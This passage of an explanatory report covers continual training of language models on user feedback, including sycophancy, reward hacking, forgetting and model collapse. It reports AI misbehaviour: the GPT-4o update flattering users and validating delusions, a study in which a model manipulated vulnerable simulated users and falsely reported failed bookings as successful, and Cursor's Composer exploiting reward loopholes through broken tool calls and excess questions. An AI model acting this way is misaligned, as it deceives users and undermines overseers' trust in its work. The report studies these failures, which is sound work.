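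Other effects grow over time. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a seven-day test captures only about 15 percent of it. A short test of a new change can therefore understate the long-term gain as well as overstate it.

### Keeping some users on an old version

A company can measure cumulative progress directly by keeping a random group of users on an old version while everyone else receives the updates. The difference between the groups at the end accounts for novelty wearing off and for any update that undid an earlier one, and it doesn't depend on which tests the company chose to count.

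*Understanding the collective impact of experiments*, by engineers at the online marketplace Etsy, describes a holdout test that lasts one quarter. In their illustration, 8 percent of traffic gets none of the quarter's changes. At the end, Etsy gives half of this group all the adopted changes at once and compares the two halves for several weeks. The combined effect usually differs from the sum of the separate results, partly because changes interfere with each other. In a made-up example, an orange navigation bar and an orange cart icon might each attract attention, but together they make the cart invisible. *What is a Holdout Group?*, from Spotify, reports cases in which experiments that had each looked positive had a negative combined effect. Neither company gives figures for the difference.

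The published figures concern single changes. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items, and most other measures of activity were up too. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the control group after three months. A loop that released whichever version won a one-week test could have made the wrong choice in both cases.

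In a test of a feedback loop, the control group should keep the old model but receive all other product changes. Otherwise, the result will combine the effects of better training and new features. The control group can be fairly small if the test measures many updates together. If ten updates raise a rate from 50 to 55 percent in total, 1,600 users per group are enough to detect the overall gain, but detecting each half-point gain would take 160,000 per group. A company with too few users to test each update may therefore still be able to measure a year's progress.

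A long-term control group has different drawbacks for a language model than for a website. The company has to keep a second model running, give some users a worse product for months, and make sure the old model still works with new tools. *SQR* (2018), a paper on staged releases, warns that companies often run long control groups without learning anything and should start one only when they have a clear question. One such question is whether the gains from successive updates last, but Cursor, Meta and Shopify have not published an answer from a long-term control group.

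### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

A safety evaluation covers one checkpoint, and a loop that runs every five hours can produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year. Experts can't spend weeks attacking each one, so the company has to decide which safety tests to repeat on every checkpoint and which changes require a full review.

Developers' accounts from 2026 only partly explain how they check updates for safety. At Meta, a new version must pass both an automated safety evaluation and a review by people who try to make it misbehave. This is feasible with a release about every five weeks. Separate filters reject unsafe requests and replies during use, whichever version is running. Shopify retrains its GraphQL agent daily and includes safety as one of four criteria in its judge's rubric. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor checks each Composer checkpoint for significant regressions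 on its test suites, but they don't name a safety test. None of the three companies explains which changes would trigger a fuller review.

Automated tests alone are weak evidence about rare failures. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 per million requests. Expert attackers find these failures faster because they choose requests that are likely to cause them.

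A full review is easy to justify after changes such as a new base model, a new source of reward, or permission to use new tools. Small updates are harder to handle, because a rule based only on the size of each update might never trigger a review. Measuring how far the current model has moved from the last fully reviewed checkpoint, for example by KL divergence on a fixed set of requests, would catch gradual change. This measurement would not be reliable by itself, since a model can change very little on average and still become dangerous on a few requests.

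## When the model learns to please or game the signal

A reward only approximates what a company wants. Early in training this matters little, because the easiest way to score better is usually to give better answers. Later, more of the gains come from answers that score well for some other reason, and quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they call it reward hacking when a model exploits a particular loophole in the signal.

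### How ratings can rise while answers get worse

Suppose people show an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw, and it can reply in three ways. A vague reply never earns a thumbs-up. A candid reply, which points out the flaw, earns one 60 percent of the time, and a flattering reply earns one 90 percent of the time. Only the candid reply is useful. The company uses the chance of a thumbs-up as the reward, with the usual penalty β for moving away from the original model. The earlier formula for the best compromise, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β), gives these results:

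| Penalty β | Vague | Candid | Flattering | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 69% | 21% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 31% | 69% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 89% |

The thumbs-up rate rises in every row as the penalty shrinks and optimisation gets stronger, so a company that watched only that rate would see steady progress. But the share of useful replies rises from 45 to 69 percent and then falls to 2 percent. At first, training mostly replaces vague replies with candid ones. Once the vague replies are nearly gone, it can raise the thumbs-up rate only by replacing candid replies with flattering ones.

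Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this kind of training makes a behaviour more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(reward/β) than the answers that don't, where a smaller β means heavier training. With light training, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but with heavy training a few very high-scoring answers can dominate the average. Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) may therefore spread even if sycophantic answers usually score worse, and a trial run with light training cannot rule this out.

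They also measured how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers, which optimises harder for the reward model's score, produced more agreement with the mistake on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others.

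User ratings may be more biased than annotators' ratings. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, because that person is likely to hold any mistaken belief the question expresses. They did not test this, but in almost all production feedback, the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

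OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

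A small shift in the reward weights can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.3 lower on user ratings. The flattering reply earns more total reward once ratings carry more than 40 percent of the weight.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and decided to trust the positive results from users.

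OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

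OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account describes its own explanation as an early assessment. Neither reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward to see whether the flattery disappeared, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), found signs of a problem in March, before the update, when OpenAI's leaders were getting puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that the version that became the update won its A/B tests because users came back more often. It also reports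 that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts agree that the company put the A/B results ahead of its testers' unease.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testers' judgments, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

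### Penalising flattery

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI went further and changed the reward. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. As with Meta's reward-model comparisons, these figures may overstate the improvement if the tests used graders similar to the one used in training.

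Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing flattery. In the business-plan example with β = 0.1, the company would subtract about 0.37 from the reward of each flattering reply. Flattering replies would stay at 5 percent, and candid ones would rise to 95 percent. The thumbs-up rate would be 61 percent, compared with 81 percent without the penalty, so the company would have to accept lower ratings to get a better assistant. It would also need a reliable way to detect flattery, because a model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

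Accepting worse ratings is hard when users complain. Some missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer by adding phrases such as "Good question". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes OpenAI as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but objects that the company did not explain how such praise differs from flattery. The Decoder reports that in October OpenAI added more personality options and made the tone warmer again, while aiming to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that this work, done with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. A company can evidently reduce a specific harm while making its model more agreeable in general.

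The best evidence that people reward flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advice-givers did. They included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which are now old, but the paper's experiments on people are less likely to go out of date. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A 2025 preprint of the study reports that participants also rated the flattering model's answers 9 percent higher in quality.

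Newer tests cover more than one kind of flattery. *SPINE* (2026) measures whether models give in when a user presses them over many turns, and *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) examines how yielding depends on the task, the model and the type of pressure.

### Two loopholes in Cursor's reward

Models can also exploit mistakes in how a company calculates the reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training.

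Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained a broken call, so these examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training probably made ordinary failures less likely, and some of the probability they lost went to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

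The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it did not write. Suppose a good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being good earns −0.2 on average, while a question earns 0. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward it always earns more on average than a risky edit, even if the user has already answered three questions. Without a fix, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor saw the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward function, though it does not say how.

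Cursor Tab also earns 0 when it makes no suggestion. The rule works well there because the programmer just keeps typing, whereas someone who has asked Composer for a fix still needs one. Meta's thumbs-up predictions undervalued clarifying questions, the opposite fault from Composer's reward. Often, only the rest of the conversation shows whether a question was worth asking, so a reward for single messages can easily overvalue or undervalue it.

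### Meta's version 12

At Meta, the reward model became unreliable when training changed the chat model too much. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7 percent on users' requests, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, but only 43.7 percent on conversations from internal testers. Engagement depth then fell 2.9 percent in the A/B test. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chat model had adapted too closely to the user conversations the reward model was built from, and had begun to produce answers the reward model could not judge well.

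Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. Correcting the reward model alone might not have worked. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chat model was imitating earlier turns of the conversations. Meta therefore also cleans up the conversations it uses for training.

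After this failure, Meta set a 65 percent limit on the reward model's win rate, and it now aims for 60. It also treats a large gap between user and internal conversations as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement grew again. One failed version is weak evidence for a threshold of exactly 65 percent, and another company's reward model might become unreliable at a lower or higher win rate than Meta's. But stopping short of the highest possible score makes sense. In the business-plan example, the model with a 60 percent thumbs-up rate was the most useful, and the one with 89 percent was nearly useless.

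### Manipulating the users who reward it

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on these with KTO, and used the newly trained model in the next round.

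Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits such as gambling in a setting where users wanted encouragement. In another setting, where the booking tool always failed without users seeing it, the model was claiming that the bookings had succeeded. It was also playing down the dangers when users wanted advice on a risky choice, and agreeing with extreme views when they talked about politics.

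Next, the team made only 2 percent of the users in the gambling-type setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to tell the two groups apart when the only difference was a user's favourite colour. In another test with a mixed group of users, nothing distinguished them at the start, so the model had to learn about them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with others.

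The safeguards often fell short. Adding standard safety examples, even up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training, and none changed when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

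These experiments show what such training can do, but not how often it does so in practice. The model was small, the users were simulated, and a real booking tool would sometimes work. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period in which training on real annotators' judgements taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. The GPT-4o update then flattered users of a real product, though OpenAI does not say that the model singled out vulnerable users. It does say that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made flattery worse, and a memory could supply the kind of clue that the small model used. Training on paid annotators' judgements is safer in this respect because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

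Users can also corrupt the feedback deliberately. A group that wants a model to promote a product or a political claim could give high ratings to answers that do, and its influence would be greater when few other users leave ratings. If ordinary users rate 1 percent of answers, 1,000 people who rate every answer leave as many ratings as 100,000 ordinary users. The resulting behaviour might appear only with certain kinds of users, which would make it hard to find. A company can limit how much each account contributes and look for unusual clusters of ratings. It can also test new versions on examples that did not come from users.

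### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people using a live product to get work done notice the cheating, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". They add, correctly, that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. In every case above, however, the reward did not capture what users wanted.

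The argument works for Composer's broken tool calls, because a user can see that the job is not done. But somebody still has to look for the pattern in these visible failures. Cursor monitored how often Composer made edits and discovered that it was asking too many clarifying questions. Engineers then had to fix the reward.

Users may expose a hidden failure too late. A customer whose flight booking failed might not find out until they reach the airport, long after their thumbs-up has entered the training data. A security hole in code can stay hidden much longer.

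The argument fails when people like the result. The participants in Cheng's experiments had no reason to report flattery as a fault, since they thought it was good advice. Users in OpenAI's A/B test also liked the GPT-4o update. OpenAI withdrew it within days of a public backlash, but that backlash came only after a much wider release of an extremely flattering model. The March version that OpenAI restored had stayed in use even though, according to The Decoder, it also had problems with sycophancy.

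Using engagement as the goal has the same weakness. Engagement falls if people leave because a model keeps making mistakes they notice, but it rises whether people return for good advice or for praise. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with anything people tire of, as they did with clickbait on Facebook. It is less clear whether they tire of flattery. Cheng's participants said they would return to the flattering model, but the researchers did not follow them for months to see whether they did.

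A company that uses A/B tests can end up optimising for engagement even if it never uses engagement as a reward. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares an A/B test, where the company adopts an update only if it keeps more users, to a step of reinforcement learning. The comparison is fair, although choosing between two finished models shapes behaviour much less than a training run with a vast number of rewards. The GPT-4o update shows that a single choice can still do harm if one candidate is much more flattering than the other.

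Meta openly optimises its chat characters for engagement, which is easier to defend for a product meant for conversation. Nie and colleagues also found that needless refusals became less common as engagement grew. Over the 15 versions, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent. They interpret this as the characters becoming more uplifting and supportive, but their main list of measures has no test for flattery, which could account for some of the rise.

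## Forgetting, outdated feedback and models that shape their own data

Repeatedly retraining a model can damage it, even with a perfect reward. Training can erase abilities that recent feedback doesn't cover, and feedback goes out of date. The model may also learn mostly from text it wrote, or from users whose habits it has changed.

### Losing old abilities

A language model uses the same weights to make small talk and to solve equations. Training it only on small talk can therefore make it worse at equations, and a loss calculated only on small talk won't show the damage. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on another kind of addition. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

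Meta's chat models had a milder case. Nie and colleagues compared version 7, the last before the public launch, with the Llama model it came from and with a much smaller Llama model:

| Benchmark | Llama 70B | Version 7 | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 60.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 51.9 |
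| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 77.4 | 72.6 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 71.7 |

Version 7 did worse on MATH and MBPP than a model with about a ninth as many weights, even though Meta had mixed Llama's own training examples into the data to protect such scores. Few people ask a chat character for help with hard mathematics, so Meta could accept the loss, but a similar drop in programming would ruin a coding assistant. Most scores held steady or rose between versions 2 and 7, perhaps because Meta starts each version from Llama again, whereas companies like Cursor keep adjusting the same weights.

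The most common remedy is replay, which means mixing old training data with the new. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models of five sizes on 12 kinds of text and found that 1 percent of old data was enough to prevent most forgetting. They measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on its original training text, and fitted this formula:

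rise in loss = *A* × *D*^*b* / ((1 + *Bp*) × *N*)^*a* + *E*

*D* is the amount of new text, *N* the number of weights and *p* the share of old data in the mix. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with the size of the model. For computer code from GitHub, *B* is 1,512 and *a* is 0.61. With 1 percent of old data, 1 + *Bp* is about 16, so the model forgets as if it had 16 times as many weights, and the first term falls by about 82 percent. But the largest model in the study had only 1.27 billion weights, and a low loss on general text does not guarantee that the model keeps every skill.

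Replaying general text can also improve performance on the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which it made the new data up to 2.06 times as efficient.

A company that starts from an open-weight model rarely has the original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. When Marek's team gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, it produced the beginnings of medical papers, essays and Python programs. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, with a KL penalty for changing its predictions on the generated text. The penalty removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty works less well when the model has little spare capacity, because new information then has to overwrite old. This most affects small models trained for a very long time, which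 are also the cheapest to serve.

Replay also works with the model's own answers to old tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on eight tasks in a row. Without replay, its scores on the first seven fell by an average of 13.9 points between learning each task and the end of training. Replaying reference answers from old tasks, in a set 1 percent the size of the new data, reduced the drop to 4.3 points. Using the model's own best answers instead reduced it to 2.3 points. The model's worst answers protected old skills less well than the reference answers did.

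Another remedy is to train only a small adapter. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) gave LoRA, the most popular kind, its reputation for learning and forgetting less than full training. But *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that LoRA does not always forget less, and in one of Marek's experiments it learned less than full training and forgot more. A newer design gives the model a large memory and updates only a few entries at a time. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), this design learned more new facts than LoRA and forgot much less. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) re-tested it on a very small model and confirmed that it forgets less, but not that it learns more. It raised accuracy on medical exam questions by 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full training.

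### Does on-policy training prevent forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised training on other people's answers with on-policy training by GRPO. Both methods taught the new task, but GRPO barely affected old abilities. A question often has many acceptable answers, and GRPO reinforces those the model was already likely to give, so the model changes less than under supervised training. Across their language models, the KL divergence between the old and new versions, measured on the new task, explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

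Reinforcement learning may not be essential to limiting forgetting. In a small image-recognition test, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct labels would change the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary supervised training, and suggests that training on data from a slightly older version of the model may limit forgetting almost as well.

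Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that these comparisons were unfair to supervised training, because researchers had chosen its settings to maximise the score on the new task. When they trained a model to use software tools with smaller steps and batches, it scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its old abilities. With carefully chosen settings, supervised training roughly matched on-policy self-distillation on two of three tasks. On the third, bar exam questions, supervised training gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On-policy training therefore looks less sensitive to badly chosen settings, and sometimes better, but it is not the only way to avoid forgetting.

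Whichever method a company uses, it has to test old abilities directly. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes predicted catastrophic forgetting. Most of the damage appeared in tests where the model had to write out its answers, including tests of programming and of refusing harmful requests. A few tests can be enough. The team picked the same training settings using only tests of general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests as it did using all nine of its test categories.

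### Feedback that goes out of date

A company also needs to know how long its feedback stays useful. Meta added new annotations to its reward models in batches. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators who had compared replies in finished conversations. Random guessing would agree 50 percent of the time.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
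|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on later batches was mostly between 55 and 60 percent, but only 50 to 55 percent when annotators had chatted with the characters themselves. The September model did no worse on December's batch than on October's, whereas its accuracy would have kept falling if it had aged gradually. The sudden drop suggests that each batch contained preferences the earlier ones did not cover, probably because the chat model and the product had changed. Examples from the same batch may also share quirks that help a reward model trained on that batch.

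Retraining on the new batch restored the accuracy without lowering it on old batches, so Meta had good reason to keep its old annotations. But those alone were not enough to judge the newest model's answers. The 10.6 percent gain in engagement depth from training on conversations with the latest model also suggests that older data needs to be supplemented with newer data.

Data also loses value because the world changes. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured this loss by training a small language model on old posts from the forum site Reddit and testing it on newer ones. They then calculated how much new text would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was worth 50 megabytes of current text. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that an unlimited amount of outdated data can be worth no more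 than a finite amount of current data.

How quickly text loses value depends on its subject. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2021), by much the same team, estimates that text about world news loses half its value in 3.0 years and text about politics in 4.6 years, while text about history takes over a century. The decline can be uneven. Political posts from 2012 lost most of their value in 2015 and early 2016, before the American presidential election.

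Depreciation limits how much useful data a company can accumulate. Suppose it collects 1 million useful examples a month and its existing stock loses 10 percent of its value each month. The stock stops growing at 10 million examples (1 million / 0.10), when the monthly loss equals the monthly intake.

| Month | Examples collected | Value in current examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 million | 4.7 million |
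| 12 | 12 million | 7.2 million |
| 24 | 24 million | 9.2 million |
| 48 | 48 million | 9.9 million |

The company collects as many examples in the third and fourth years as in the first two, but the value of its stock of examples rises by only 0.7 million. To raise the ceiling to 20 million, it would have to double its monthly intake or halve the depreciation.

The 10 percent monthly loss is an assumption, and it means that feedback loses half its value in under seven months. Even text about world news loses only about 2 percent a month, but feedback on a particular model's mistakes could age much faster when a new version comes out every few weeks. Sometimes a complaint becomes useless because the model no longer makes the mistake, in which case the company has already had the benefit. But if it becomes useless because a tax rule has changed, what the model learned from it is now wrong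 too.

### Training on the model's own output

Much of the data in a feedback loop is text the model wrote, such as accepted edits and highly rated replies. A model that learns from its own output without any check gradually loses rare outputs. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die that is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. Each number has a 16 percent chance of never coming up, so on average about one of the six disappears in the first round, and it can never return. A language model can lose unusual but correct answers in the same way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that limited capacity and imperfect training add further errors in every generation. The resulting decline is called model collapse.

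Collapse is much less of a threat if the original data stays in the training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the real data, but not when it was added to everything collected before. A toy model shows why. It consists of a single number, the average length of people's messages, estimated from a sample with an error variance of 1. If each generation learns only from a sample of the previous one's output, it adds another error of the same size, so the variance is 10 after ten generations and keeps rising. If each sample is added to all the earlier ones, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the data and adds only 1/100 to the variance. The total after ten generations is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, and it stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

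In this second case, the share of real data shrinks towards zero, yet the error stays limited. *Position* (2025) uses this to argue that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but not necessary. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, in which as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. The two results are compatible because the error can stay limited without continuing to fall, but a company that hopes its gains will grow needs the error to keep falling.

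According to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), theoretical work shows that retraining a model on outputs that people have selected gradually optimises it for their preferences and can prevent collapse. But selection also narrows the range of its outputs. Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers are detailed and 10 percent are brief, and users accept 50 percent of the detailed ones and 60 percent of the brief ones. If the company trains only on accepted answers, the ratio of brief to detailed answers rises by 20 percent each cycle. Brief answers make up half the total after 12 cycles and 96 percent after 30, even though users liked the detailed ones nearly as much.

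A biased judge makes model collapse worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that selection based on a narrow set of local data removes the variety that repeated training needs. Companies can counter this by setting quotas for different kinds of answers and keeping human-written examples in the training data.

### A small model that learned every night

Kongsilp (November 2026) tested selection over far more cycles than most studies, in 127 runs of up to a year. Most runs took place in the simulated shop described earlier, where various judges decided which attempts the model learned from.

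| Who judged the attempts | Average score out of 100 after 14 days | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, given the user's comments | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that waited for a clear verdict | 45 | 15 after 60 days |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | Not tested |

Learning from its own successes did not ruin the model when the judge identified them correctly. When the model judged itself, it improved for about a week and then declined, and none of the four adapter designs prevented this. In the 14-day runs, the larger the share of failures among the accepted attempts, the worse the final score. That correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost only failures. The first night is better evidence because every run started at about the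 same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with 3 points or fewer.

Keeping failures out of the training data did not prevent a decline over longer periods. The four runs that did well for two weeks with the separate judge fell to between 9 and 22 points by day 60, although at most 10 percent of their training examples were wrong. These runs took in only about two examples a day, compared with 20 or more in runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether the shortage caused the decline, because runs with even fewer examples had held up in a separate 14-day experiment.

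At the simulated customer-service desk, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking, and often thanked it after a failure. As a result, 80 percent of the conversations that the separate judge accepted were failures, and the larger of two models tested fell from 25 to 2 percent on airline tasks. Using the true outcome instead of the judge's verdict avoided this, but about three-quarters of the successes came from airline tasks. That model then improved from 28 to 35 percent on airline tasks but fell from 32 to 10 percent on phone support, which it never practised.

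The model kept improving, or at least held its gains, only when the judge could recognise failures. If the judge relied on users' reactions, the users also had to be able to see the result. A steady and balanced supply of examples probably matters too. Larger models and real users may behave differently. The skill in the shop was also unusually simple, since the model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps.

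### When users adapt to the model

Training data can also change because users adjust to the model. People who always get long answers may come to expect them, or may leave if they dislike them. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a social version of this loop, in which the machine-written text that people keep becomes part of a community's language and later appears in training data. This text can change how people write even if nobody retrains the model.

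*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles down when a model shapes its own data. A prediction is performative if using it changes what it is meant to predict. In the paper's setup, a company repeatedly fits its model to the data that resulted from using the previous version, and each change to the model is at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before. Here ε measures how much the data shifts when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If εβ/γ is below 1, the changes shrink and the model approaches a stable point.

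For example, suppose an assistant has one setting, the length of its answers. Users' preferred length is 100 words plus ε times the length they are used to, and each retraining sets the length to the one they now prefer. If the loss is half the squared difference between the assistant's length and the preferred length, β and γ are both 1, so the factor is ε.

| Retraining | Length with a factor of 0.5 | Length with a factor of 1.2 |
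|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 words | 300 words |
| 1 | 250 | 460 |
| 2 | 225 | 652 |
| 3 | 213 | 882 |
| 10 | 200 | 4,453 |

With a factor of 0.5, each change is half the last, and the length settles at 200 words. With 1.2, each change is 20 percent larger, and the answers grow without limit. Real users would eventually stop wanting longer answers, so ε would fall. The theorem also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which large language models do not have. Meta's test with fresh conversations suggests that a new model changes the data it receives, but none of Meta, Cursor and Shopify has published an estimate of ε.

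A company can make its model more stable by penalising changes. In the example with a factor of 1.2, a penalty as strong as the loss for moving away from the original 300 words doubles γ and halves the factor to 0.6. The length then settles at 500 words, although users with no experience of the assistant would want only 100.

A stable model can also be a poor choice because dissatisfied users leave and stop giving feedback. Suppose 600 people prefer short answers and 400 prefer long ones. If the assistant gives long answers, 500 of the 600 leave, and 80 percent of the remaining users prefer long answers. Retraining on their feedback keeps the answers long, and the company sees no sign of a problem in the data. Short answers would have suited 200 more people, and would have been just as stable if most of the people who prefer long answers had left instead. Perdomo and colleagues prove that,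 under their assumptions, a stable model must be close to the best one if users barely react to the model, but there is no such guarantee when they react strongly. The company could check for this problem by giving short answers to a random sample of new users, before they have had a reason to leave, and by asking former users why they left.

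## How much each additional unit of feedback adds

Even when feedback is honest and recent, each additional piece usually improves a model less than the one before. Part of the reason is that halving the standard error of an estimate from a random sample takes four times as much data. Suppose an assistant's short answers satisfy half its users, and the company estimates this share from a random sample of *n* of them. The standard error is √(0.25/*n*), which is 5 percentage points with 100 users, 2.5 with 400 and 1.25 with 1,600.

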